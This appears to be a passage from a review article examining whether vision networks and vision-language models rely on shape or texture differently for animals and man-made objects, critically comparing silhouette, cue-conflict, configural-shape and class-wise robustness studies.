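Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 20 classes. Ten are shape-dominant classes, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, which people identify mainly by their structure. The other ten are texture-dominant classes, such as strawberry, brain coral, cheetah and dishrag, which people identify mainly by their surface.

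Each image shows only one cue. To make a shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. Kim and colleagues used 300 photographs per class, 6,000 in all, and removed poor cue images. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main analyses without removing any.

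They score each cue by the mean reciprocal rank of the right label among all the model's labels:

sensitivity to a cue = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of images showing that cue and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the right label for image *i*. ("Sensitivity" here means how well a model recognises a cue shown alone, not how much accuracy it loses when an image changes.) If the right label comes 1st, 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th for five hourglasses, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.55. With ranks of 1, 1, 100, 100 and 100, it would be 0.41, although the top answer is right for two of the five images in both cases.

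Unlike the mean rank that Baker and colleagues used, this score depends mostly on the images where the model ranked the correct label at or near the top. It can also create category differences. If the label list contains both "cheetah" and "leopard", a model that puts "leopard" first for a patch of cheetah fur gets at most 0.5 for that image, even though it has recognised the spots. Classes without close look-alikes rarely lose points this way.

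To compare preferences, Kim and colleagues divide the shape score by the sum of the shape and texture scores. This ratio doesn't show how high either score is, but they also report the two scores separately.

People and networks both recognised the new images much better:

| | Cue-conflict test | REFINED-BIAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between people on shape (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between people on texture (kappa) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
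| People's accuracy on shape | 78% | 99% |
| People's accuracy on texture | 42% | 87% |
| Convolutional networks' accuracy on shape | 4% | 46% |
| Convolutional networks' accuracy on texture | 21% | 63% |

Kappa measures how often people give the same answer, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The network figures use only each network's top answer among all labels.

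The comparison overstates the advantage of the new images because the two tasks differ. A cue-conflict image contains a second, misleading cue, and a network's single top answer can't match both. The network's shape and texture accuracies on these images therefore can't add up to more than 100%, while those on REFINED-BIAS add up to 109%. Kim and colleagues also chose classes with unusually recognisable cues. Some of the improvement must come from cleaner images, but the table doesn't show how much.

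### What hand-picking the classes costs

The texture-dominant group includes both a cheetah and a dishrag, so dividing classes into shape-dominant and texture-dominant does not separate animals from man-made objects. A difference in results between animals and man-made objects could therefore reflect the mix of classes in the test. Suppose that removing texture lowers a model's score by 60 points on every texture-dominant class and 20 on every shape-dominant one, whether or not the class is an animal. If three-quarters of the animals in a test are texture-dominant but only a quarter of the man-made objects are, the average loss will be 50 points for animals and 30 for man-made objects. The 20-point gap would be real for that test, but it would come entirely from the choice of classes, and adding more zebras and cheetahs would widen it.

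REFINED-BIAS can't show whether this happens. It has 20 classes of 300 images each, and each class is apparently used to test only its dominant cue, shape or texture. Cheetahs would therefore have no shape score to compare with their texture score, and hourglasses would have no texture score. The shape-dominant classes that Kim and colleagues name as examples are also all man-made, so a high shape score may not show whether a network can recognise a bear by its outline.

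The balance between the two cues also depends on which classes are chosen. A standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference in the new test, scoring 0.56 on shape and 0.57 on texture. In the cue-conflict test with restricted labels, 78% of its matching answers followed the texture. The new result is better evidence that the network can use both cues, but an even split on 20 chosen classes doesn't imply an even split across ImageNet, because ten harder shapes would have made the same network look biased towards texture.

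Kim and colleagues also tested classes without a distinctive cue. They compared standard ResNet-50s with others trained in ways meant to encourage the use of shape. Four kinds of this training produced a significant preference for shape on the classes with distinctive cues (*p* = 0.002 to 0.018), but none did on the ambiguous classes (*p* = 0.068 to 0.919). They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes.

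That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the training changes how networks handle distinctive classes and does little for the others. A test with only distinctive classes would miss this difference between categories. Kim and colleagues also judge their test partly by whether it confirms the expected effects of training. If they leave out classes that don't show those effects, they are less likely to discover that the expectation was wrong for some classes.

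### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue at a time in normal photographs, which avoids both the conflict and the need for distinctive classes. They weaken shape by shuffling tiles of the image, and texture by applying a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness and colour but preserves strong edges.

In one experiment, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the filter and 83% after a three-by-three shuffle, but only 28% after a six-by-six shuffle, which breaks up most local shapes. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% on the same three tests. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, not on texture. This could also explain why it seemed to prefer texture in the cue-conflict test, where pictures of many bottles or clocks counted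 as textures but contained plenty of local shape. The reliance varies between models. After the six-by-six shuffle, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, and a CLIP model kept 76%, the same as people.

However, the manipulations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The network may have lost more accuracy from the shuffle partly because the shuffle removed more. Shuffling also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. When Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an eight-by-eight grid over unshuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54. Shuffling the tiles of the same grid lowered it to 0.07, so the lines account for some but not all of the loss.

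The filter is weaker than the shuffle, but this matters less when comparing categories, because bears and hammers can be compared under the same filter. The same settings can still remove different amounts of information from each category. For example, the filter smooths away much more fine detail from a bear's fur than from a polished hammer head.

Burgert and colleagues could repeat the analysis for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is an advantage over a hand-picked test. On average, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on a class after the filter and 24% after the six-by-six shuffle. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the classes, so up to 120 classes don't follow the overall pattern.

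The filter also did more harm here than with the 16 broad categories, where the standard ResNet-50 kept 80%. One likely reason is that telling narrow categories apart, such as dog breeds, requires more surface detail. Another is that a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs in the smaller experiment with high confidence.

Burgert and colleagues found some exceptions. Recognition of corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape. Recognition depended unusually heavily on texture for classes including the Chesapeake Bay retriever, stingray, American alligator, sidewinder (a kind of rattlesnake), bath towel and bolete (a mushroom). Four of these six are animals, which fits the 2018 results, but Burgert and colleagues chose them as examples, so they are weak evidence about animals in general. The paper gives no separate averages for animals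 and man-made objects. Sorting its 1,000 class scores into those two groups would give a far larger comparison than the 40 silhouettes of 2018, and would not rely on hand-picked classes.

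## What newer classifiers and vision-language models show

It is still unclear whether current models show the gap between animals and man-made objects that Baker and colleagues found in 2018 with AlexNet and VGG-19, which are long out of date. Researchers have since tested transformers, CLIP-type models and vision-language models on silhouettes, rearranged parts and cue-conflict images, but the studies closest to the 2018 comparison don't repeat it. Some used only animals, others mainly report averages over both groups, and the one that did compare the groups used much narrower labels for animals than for objects. However, the best newer networks clearly can tell animals apart by the arrangement of their parts.

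### Silhouettes from six sets of images

Baranwal and colleagues asked 26 vision-language models to name objects shown in full colour and as white silhouettes. Seven were proprietary, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. All date from 2025 or earlier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so "snake" was marked wrong for a green mamba.

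The images came from six collections. The table gives averages for 16 of the open-weight models, and its last column shows the loss as a fraction of full-colour accuracy.

| Image set | Content | Labels | Full colour | Silhouette | Loss in points | Share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-S | ImageNet classes with distinct outlines | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% | 35.3 | 85% |
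| PASCAL VOC | Broad classes, such as bus and potted plant | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% | 19.3 | 30% |
| DIS5K | Objects with intricate outlines | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% | 13.5 | 34% |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 9.8 | 93% |
| WTP-Bench | Pokémon, the creatures of a video-game series | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 75% |
| ThinObject5K | Thin objects, such as poles and combs | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% | 0.9 | 2% |

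The models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on bird species than on the broad classes of PASCAL VOC. However, they named only 10.5% of the birds correctly in full colour, so they could not have lost more than 10.5 points. They lost a larger share of their accuracy on birds than on anything else.

The order in points also depends on the model. LLaVA 1.5 13B, one of the open-weight models, lost 24.8 points on ImageNet-S, 30.2 on DIS5K and 31.9 on PASCAL VOC. ImageNet-S, which has the largest loss in the table, therefore had the smallest of the three for this model. As shares of its accuracy in full colour, these losses were 91%, 43% and 36%, which is the same order as in the table. (Single figures in the paper need some caution. Baranwal and colleagues count 19 open-weight models but list 18, and they give this model's accuracy on coloured Pokémon as 1.81% in one table and 7.16% in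 another.)

### Object type, label detail or image source?

The models lost at least 75% of their accuracy on ImageNet-S, the birds and the Pokémon, and at most 34% on the other three sets. This appears to fit the 2018 result. The birds are all animals, the Pokémon are mostly animal-like, and every ImageNet-S class that Baranwal and colleagues name is an animal, such as the beagle and the green mamba. They describe DIS5K and ThinObject5K as containing rigid man-made structures.

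But object type can't be the whole explanation, because the models lost 34% of their accuracy on DIS5K and only 2% on ThinObject5K. The animal sets also have the narrowest labels. In CUB-200, for example, a model must distinguish a Clark's nutcracker from an American crow, and the models confused these two more than 210 times. For 137 of the 200 species, none of the 26 models recognised a single silhouette. "American crow" was a common wrong answer, so the models may often have recognised the silhouette as a bird but not identified the species.

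The number of labels matters less than how similar the labeled objects' outlines are. ThinObject5K has almost as many labels as CUB-200, but the models' performance barely dropped on it. They still mistook mops for brooms over 245 times, so fine distinctions between categories cause errors among man-made objects too.

The Pokémon results partly test the effect of label detail, because Baranwal and colleagues scored the same answers strictly and leniently. The strict score required the exact species and form, while the lenient one accepted any member of the same evolutionary family, a group of Pokémon that turn into one another in the games.

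| Model | Strict: colour → silhouette | Share lost | Lenient: colour → silhouette | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% → 49.5% | 37% | 84.7% → 62.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% → 23.0% | 71% | 91.4% → 35.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% → 53.1% | 18% | 81.9% → 68.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% → 8.5% | 83% | 68.7% → 15.5% | 77% |

With lenient scoring, all four models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, but most of the loss remained. Narrow labels therefore explain some of the sensitivity on this set. They might explain more of it on the birds, because even the lenient score requires a model to pick one family out of many, which is much harder than answering "bird".

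The table also shows that models lose different amounts of accuracy on the same images. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate in full colour, but Gemini lost nearly twice as many points on the silhouettes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost only 0.2 points, from 27.6% to 27.4%. If sensitivity on a single set varies this much between models, the gap between animals and man-made objects may also vary a lot, and a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the others.

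The images are a third possible explanation. The Pokémon are game artwork, whereas the other sets consist mostly of photographs. The colour images also keep their original background, while the silhouettes are cropped tightly around the object. A thin pole that fills little of a photograph may be larger and easier to see as a silhouette, which could offset some of the loss of surface detail. Baranwal and colleagues think the loss on ThinObject5K was small because wires, poles and combs have little surface texture. This is plausible, but separating it from the effect of cropping would require a test with cropped colour images.

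### A chart that does separate animals from objects

Baranwal and colleagues compare broad groups directly in one chart. They report that accuracy on silhouettes of birds and other animals fell to single digits, while the models could still recognise vehicles and indoor objects moderately well. Of their results, this one comes closest to the 2018 comparison, and it points in the same direction.

The chart is weak evidence that the 2018 gap has survived. Baranwal and colleagues describe its animals as fine-grained and its vehicles and indoor objects as coarse, so the animals differ from the other objects in label detail as well as type. They give no percentages for the four groups in the text. According to the caption, the results come from the Pokémon set, which is very unlikely to contain ordinary vehicles and furniture, so it isn't clear which images the chart covers.

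The complete failures included both animals and objects. None of the 26 models recognised silhouettes of the green mamba, the blue jay, the fire extinguisher, the monitor or boots, although their average accuracy on these five classes in full colour was between 44% and 56%. A monitor seen from the front is a rectangle, and people might well fail to name it too. The only human result in the paper is for Pokémon, where dedicated fans recognise about 70% of the first generation. Without human results for the other sets, it is hard to tell whether a model is weak or the silhouette doesn't contain enough information.

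Class-by-class comparisons are also less reliable when models overuse certain labels. The models labelled ImageNet-S silhouettes "Afghan hound" more than 17,800 times. A model that defaults to this label when it can't recognise a silhouette will still be correct on Afghan hounds, so it will look less sensitive to image changes in that class than it is. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often the model gives each label to silhouettes of other classes.

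### More than 200 networks and 240 images

The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported in September on a study led by the neuroscientist Biyu He, who compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Her team altered 240 images in several ways. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed a surface such as fur without an outline. Still others showed many small objects side by side, which preserved the object's details but not its usual outline.

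No network matched the human pattern of recognition across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall silhouette was available. The weakness that Baker and colleagues found in two early networks is therefore still common, though this result is about silhouettes in general, not differences between categories.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most of the networks failed. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. VGG-19 had made a similar mistake in 2018, when it called a glass peacock a "water jug".

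Both failures that Deutschlandfunk mentions involve animals, but it gives no separate success rates for animals and objects. The choice of filling could also affect a comparison between the two. Small crosses look like the surface of several man-made things and of hardly any animal, so the likely wrong answers are all man-made. A filling of scales or spots would make animals the likely wrong answers instead. Testing whether animal outlines are harder for networks would require putting both kinds of filling on both animal and object outlines.

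### Tests that use only animals

Two other studies examine global shape more closely, but neither includes man-made objects. In the older one, *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) compared normal animal silhouettes with altered versions. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the two, which kept the local features but disrupted their arrangement. They concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together.

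The method has two weaknesses, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Doshi and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form a different animal in each. For example, the tiles of a wolf can be rearranged into an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network can't tell the animals apart just by checking which tiles are present.

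Doshi and colleagues made these pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the program calculates changes that would make the picture look more like a wolf. It also shuffles the tiles and calculates changes that would make the shuffled picture look more like an elephant. It then puts the second set of changes back into the original tile order and combines the two sets. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

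The test has 72 such pairs, made from nine animals (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf). A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals named correctly / all pairs.

A network that labels both pictures in a wolf–elephant pair "wolf" scores zero for that pair, even though one label is correct. Random guessing among nine animals would get both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the pairs, or 1.2%. Unlike the shape bias, this score can't rise merely because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

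Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

| Network | How it learned | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural shape score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
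| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are CLIP-type models. If a network's two answers in a pair were independent, a score of 77.8% would mean it named about 88% of the individual pictures correctly, and a score of 23.6% would mean about 49%. People saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by a mask of random grey pixels, and then chose among nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

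General accuracy doesn't explain these differences. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels classified 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the SigLIP model 75.0%, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Their answer formats differed, since SigLIP compared each picture with text prompts for the categories, while most of the other networks used ImageNet labels. But the format can't explain the whole gap, because EVA-CLIP also used ImageNet labels and scored as high as SigLIP.

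The BagNet results make it unlikely that a network could solve the puzzles from the seams alone, where different tiles meet in the two arrangements. BagNets can only use small regions of an image, at most 33 pixels across in the version shown above, and all three versions scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. They classify up to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so they should have scored much higher if the seams were enough.

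Doshi and colleagues also restricted DINOv2's attention while it was running. Attention is the step in each layer of a transformer in which every patch of the image takes in information from the others. The score dropped sharply when they limited attention in a middle layer to patches at most one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they allowed only more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore seems to rely on relations between distant parts of the animal, as one would expect of a network that uses global shape.

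Three methods known to raise shape bias, including training on images with altered textures, had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can therefore have a high shape bias and still be poor at using the arrangement of an animal's parts.

Given these results, the 2018 claim that shape played almost no part in how networks classified animals no longer holds for the best networks, at least if shape includes the arrangement of visible parts such as eyes and legs. But a network that classifies these pictures correctly might still fail on silhouettes, which show only the animal's outline.

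The results don't show whether networks still do worse on animals than on man-made objects. A network that solves 78% of the animal pairs might solve 95% of pairs made from hammers, teapots and bicycles, or only 60%. The same program could generate those pairs. If people found them as easy as the animal pairs, a difference in a network's scores would be much better evidence of a gap between the categories than the 2018 silhouettes, because the network couldn't recognise either group from its local pieces.

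Even differences among the nine animals would be hard to interpret. Each animal appears in only about 16 of the 144 pictures, so one picture changes its result by about six percentage points. Doshi and colleagues also scored each animal by its highest-scoring ImageNet class. The lizard has 11 such classes, the tiger eight (including other big cats) and the bunny only three, so lizards have more chances than bunnies to get the top score.

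### Shape bias in vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on the standard cue-conflict images, which cover five animal and eleven man-made categories. In the main version of the test, the prompt listed all 16 categories and asked the model to answer with the letter of the best one. In another version, the model briefly described the image and a second program matched the description to a category.

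In the multiple-choice test, shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. The average was 61.6%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96% for people. The average for descriptions was similar, at 63.9%. These results are pooled across categories, so they show that the models followed shape more often than the ResNet-50 overall, but not whether they did so for animals.

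Anyone could check this without running the models again, because Gavrikov and colleagues published each model's answer to every image. With 75 images per shape category, each model has answers for 375 images with animal shapes and 825 with man-made shapes. Checking would mean counting the shape and texture answers in each group, though the weaknesses of the cue-conflict images would remain.

Those weaknesses matter when interpreting the six images, out of 1,200, for which every model tested gave an answer that matched neither cue. The paper shows four of them, and the shapes are two bears, a keyboard and a knife. Three of the four have the texture of an oven. Bears may be hard to recognise by shape, but oven texture may also be hard to recognise or may hide the shape underneath it. There are too few examples to tell.

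### What the prompt and the training can change

A vision-language model usually consists of an image network, often taken from CLIP, and a language model that turns its output into words. The image network's output contains information about both cues, but the language model's answer tends to reflect only one of them. Gavrikov and colleagues found that three models gave nearly all the probability to a single answer letter. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable answer usually didn't match the other cue. A wrong answer for a bear therefore doesn't prove that the image network missed the bear's shape. Cutler and colleagues found something similar in a plain classifier, whose accuracy on shape rose greatly when they retrained only the last layer.

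The wording of the question matters because the language model has some influence on whether the answer follows shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting shape bias as feedback. With the best prompts, shape bias went as low as 49% and as high as 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the two extremes were 23.3 points apart.

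Texture prompts generally had more effect than shape prompts, because the neutral question already gave results similar to the shape prompt. People can't switch freely between shape and texture either. In the original cue-conflict study, people told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Changing the image had a much larger effect on shape bias than changing the prompt. When Gavrikov and colleagues cut the images into 28-by-28-pixel patches and shuffled the patches, the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B fell to 8.4%.

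The averages don't show whether a prompt affects all categories equally, and there is reason to expect that it doesn't. The test's bottle "texture" is often a group of small bottles, so a model asked for the primary texture might answer "elephant" for elephant skin but not treat the bottles as a texture. The prompt would then have more effect on images with animal textures, even if the model interpreted the request correctly. An evaluator should therefore use the same prompt for all categories, and preferably repeat the comparison with a few other prompts.

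Training can also change how shape bias is distributed across the categories. Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became normal, to imitate how human sight develops from birth to age 25. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a median shape bias of 34% across the 16 categories. Three versions of the new training raised this to 70%, 83% and 90%. On ordinary images, the first version was about two percentage points more accurate than the normally trained network, and the second was about four points less accurate.

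Further experiments simulated the development of sharpness, contrast and colour separately and in combination. Contrast had by far the largest effect, with a median shape bias of 73% alone, compared with 41% for sharpness alone. Combining all three gave 85% and the most consistent shape bias across the categories. The same kind of network can therefore become more even when its training changes, so uneven shape bias is not a fixed property of the categories.

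The spread could have narrowed because the animal categories caught up or because a few weak man-made categories did, so the median and the spread don't show whether the animal categories benefited most.

Training can also have the opposite effect on the average. The CLIP image network used in several LLaVA models has a shape bias of 59.8% when it chooses among text labels. Gavrikov and colleagues report that a version fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels reaches only 32.1%. A result for a CLIP model may therefore not hold after it is adapted to a fixed list of classes, so evaluators have to test the particular version they want to know about.

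### Animals and objects hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form the shape of something else, such as a cat made of clouds. There are 16 hidden shapes in 11 kinds of scene. The shapes are again five animals (bird, cat, dog, dolphin and panda) and eleven man-made objects, including a fork, a guitar, a mug and a teapot. The texture of each shape comes from the scene, so fur can't help identify the animals.

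Most models rarely named the hidden shape:

| Model | Named the hidden shape |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, normal training | 8.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, strongest developmental training | 36.2% |

The vision-language models had to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, which Lu and colleagues then matched to the hidden shapes and the scenes. Naming something in the scene was arguably also correct, because the image contained both the scene and the hidden shape. The low scores therefore partly reflect which of two correct answers a model gave, and a model might well have named the hidden shape if the prompt had asked only about hidden animals and objects.

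Lu and colleagues pool their results across all 16 shapes. Splitting them into animals and objects would give a fairly precise comparison if the shapes appear about equally often, since there would be roughly 430 pictures of each, compared with the 40 silhouettes in the 2018 study. The split would work best for higher-scoring models, whose scores leave more room for a gap.

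## Corruptions, adversarial changes and data augmentation, class by class

Noise, blur and deliberate attacks weaken several cues in an image at once, whereas silhouettes and shuffled tiles remove particular ones. Networks are much less robust to noise, blur and attacks on some classes than on others. On one well-studied set of ten classes, they are generally more robust on vehicles than on animals. This pattern is harder to find in larger sets, and several recent benchmarks for vision-language models don't break down their results in a way that would show it.

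Common corruptions are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise or blur, while adversarial perturbations target a particular model. The usual defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images paired with their correct labels. It can be seen as a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered or newly generated images to the training set.

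### Cats, dogs and frogs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of these differences. Many of its experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs with four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse). Every class has the same number of training images, so rarity can't explain why a model does worse on some classes than on others.

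A normally trained ResNet-56 classified 92.9% of the unchanged test images correctly, but only 83.7% of the cats, its weakest class. After adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, it averaged 78.9% on unchanged images, and its weakest class was about 30 points lower. Adversarial training therefore reduced the accuracy of the weakest class by about 35 points, compared with 14 points for the average.

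Under attack, the adversarially trained network averaged 48.8% accuracy, and its accuracy on cats was a little over 30 points lower. If cats were also the weakest class on unchanged images, as they usually were, their accuracy fell from about 49% to about 18%. On that assumption, cats were hardly more sensitive to the attack when measured in points, since they and the average class both lost roughly 30. But cats lost about 60% of their initial accuracy, compared with 38% for the average class.

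Networks of different designs tended to have the same weak classes. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class was above or below a network's average, and compared these patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was above 0.93 for every pair of networks on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the learning schedule made almost no difference.

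The ranking of classes depended on the type of image change. Cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most common corruptions, especially frost and pixelation. With Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, accuracy was much higher on frogs than on any other class. But the network also labelled many noisy pictures of other things "frog", much as vision-language models overused "Afghan hound" for silhouettes, so its high accuracy on frogs doesn't mean it could recognize them through the noise.

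### Two ways in which adversarial training can widen a gap

Xu and colleagues (2021) used a simplified example to show how adversarial training can produce severe differences between classes. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that one class in this example varied more than the other and was therefore harder to learn.

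Hu and colleagues examined another possible cause, a difference in how common the classes are. In one of their examples, each object has 4 strong features and 48 weak ones. The strong features average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, the weak ones average +0.5 and −0.5, and all have the same random variation. An attacker may shift every feature by 0.75. That is enough to reverse the weak features, so the best robust classifier ignores them. Its error on the rarer class, when there is no attack, is

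error = Φ(log *R* − 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *R* is how many times more common the other class is. If both classes are equally common, log *R* is 0 and the error is 2.3% for each. If the other class is about 7.4 times as common, log *R* is 2, and the error on the rarer class rises to 50%, while the error on the common class stays below 0.1%. A classifier trained without regard to attacks would use the weak features too, and would have an error below 0.1% on both.

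CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class frequency can't explain models' weak performance on cats, but differences in how much the images vary within each class could.

### A robustness score for each class

Attacking a network is slow, and the result depends on the attack. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, instead calculate robustness from the network's confidence. They start from the GREAT Score, an existing measure that gives one number per network, and divide it by class. For an image *x*, let *p*(right) be the confidence in the correct class and *p*(wrong) the highest confidence in any other class. The score of the image is

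*g*(*x*) = √(π/2) × max(*p*(right) − *p*(wrong), 0).

If a network gives a picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the margin is 0.50 and the score is 1.253 × 0.50 = 0.63. If "dog" gets the higher value, the score is zero. The score is supposed to be a guaranteed minimum for the size of change that could alter the answer, where size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The guarantee assumes that the images come from a generative model that imitates the real data well.

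The score for class *k*, written Ω*ₖ*, is the mean of *g* over the images of that class. Shah and colleagues then summarise the differences between *K* classes in several ways:

- range = highest Ω*ₖ* − lowest Ω*ₖ*
- Gini coefficient = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |Ω*ᵢ* − Ω*ⱼ*| / (2*K*² × mean Ω)
- worst-class score = lowest Ω*ₖ*
- penalised score = mean Ω − 0.5 × range

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when all classes have the same score. Unlike the range, it depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. Two classes with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 have a range of 0.2 and a Gini coefficient of 0.17. Doubling both scores doubles the range to 0.4 but doesn't change the Gini coefficient.

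None of these measures separates sensitivity from general difficulty, so a class that a network often gets wrong in ordinary photographs will have a low score even if an attack makes little further difference.

### Vehicles score higher than animals, with exceptions

Shah and colleagues scored 22 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers that resist attacks. Seventeen were trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The analysis is new, but most of the networks date from about 2019 to 2021.

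Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dog in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten, truck in two and horse in five. The highest-scoring network, listed as AugWRN_ext, had these class scores:

| Vehicle | Score | Animal | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automobile | 0.654 | Horse | 0.598 |
| Truck | 0.621 | Frog | 0.518 |
| Ship | 0.613 | Bird | 0.463 |
| Airplane | 0.579 | Dog | 0.444 |
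| | | Deer | 0.430 |
| | | Cat | 0.335 |

For this network, the vehicles are more robust than the animals on average (0.62 versus 0.46), but the horse scores higher than the airplane.

The vehicles have the higher average in all 17 networks. Cats and dogs are easily mistaken for each other, so they might account for the whole difference. Leaving both out reduces the gap but usually doesn't remove it:

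| Network | Vehicles | All six animals | Animals without cat and dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugWRN_ext | 0.617 | 0.465 | 0.502 |
| Rony2019 | 0.292 | 0.176 | 0.208 |
| Sehwag_Proxy | 0.284 | 0.199 | 0.265 |
| Ding_MMA | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

When cats and dogs are excluded, vehicles still do better than the remaining animals in every one of the 17 networks except Ding_MMA. This is better evidence of a group difference than the count of weakest classes, which involves only two animals. But all 17 networks learned from the same data set and classified the same ten classes, so their results are far from independent. CIFAR-10 has no tools, furniture or clothes, so its vehicles can't represent man-made objects in general.

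### On ImageNet, the weakest class is usually a man-made one

Shah and colleagues name viaduct as the weakest class in three of the five ImageNet networks and cattail as the strongest in all five, but the class codes they print, n04525038 and n12057211, belong to velvet and yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include cattail. With either pair of names, the weakest class is man-made and the strongest is a plant, contrary to what the CIFAR-10 results would suggest.

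Judging by the class codes, the weakest classes in the other two networks were the sidewinder, a snake, and the maillot, a swimsuit. Velvet was already one of the hard classes in the ImageNet competitions of 2012 to 2014, and fabric has no characteristic outline. Velvet's score of 0.003 or less may therefore reflect how hard it is to recognise in any photograph.

The highest and lowest scores among 1,000 classes are also weak evidence about group averages. A network could do better on man-made objects as a whole even if velvet is its weakest class. Comparing animals with man-made objects would require averaging the scores of all the classes in each group, but the paper gives individual class scores only for CIFAR-10.

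### Are more robust networks more unequal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to have larger differences between classes. They base this on the range of class scores, which has a rank correlation of +0.90 with the average score among the 17 CIFAR-10 networks. A correlation of +1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order.

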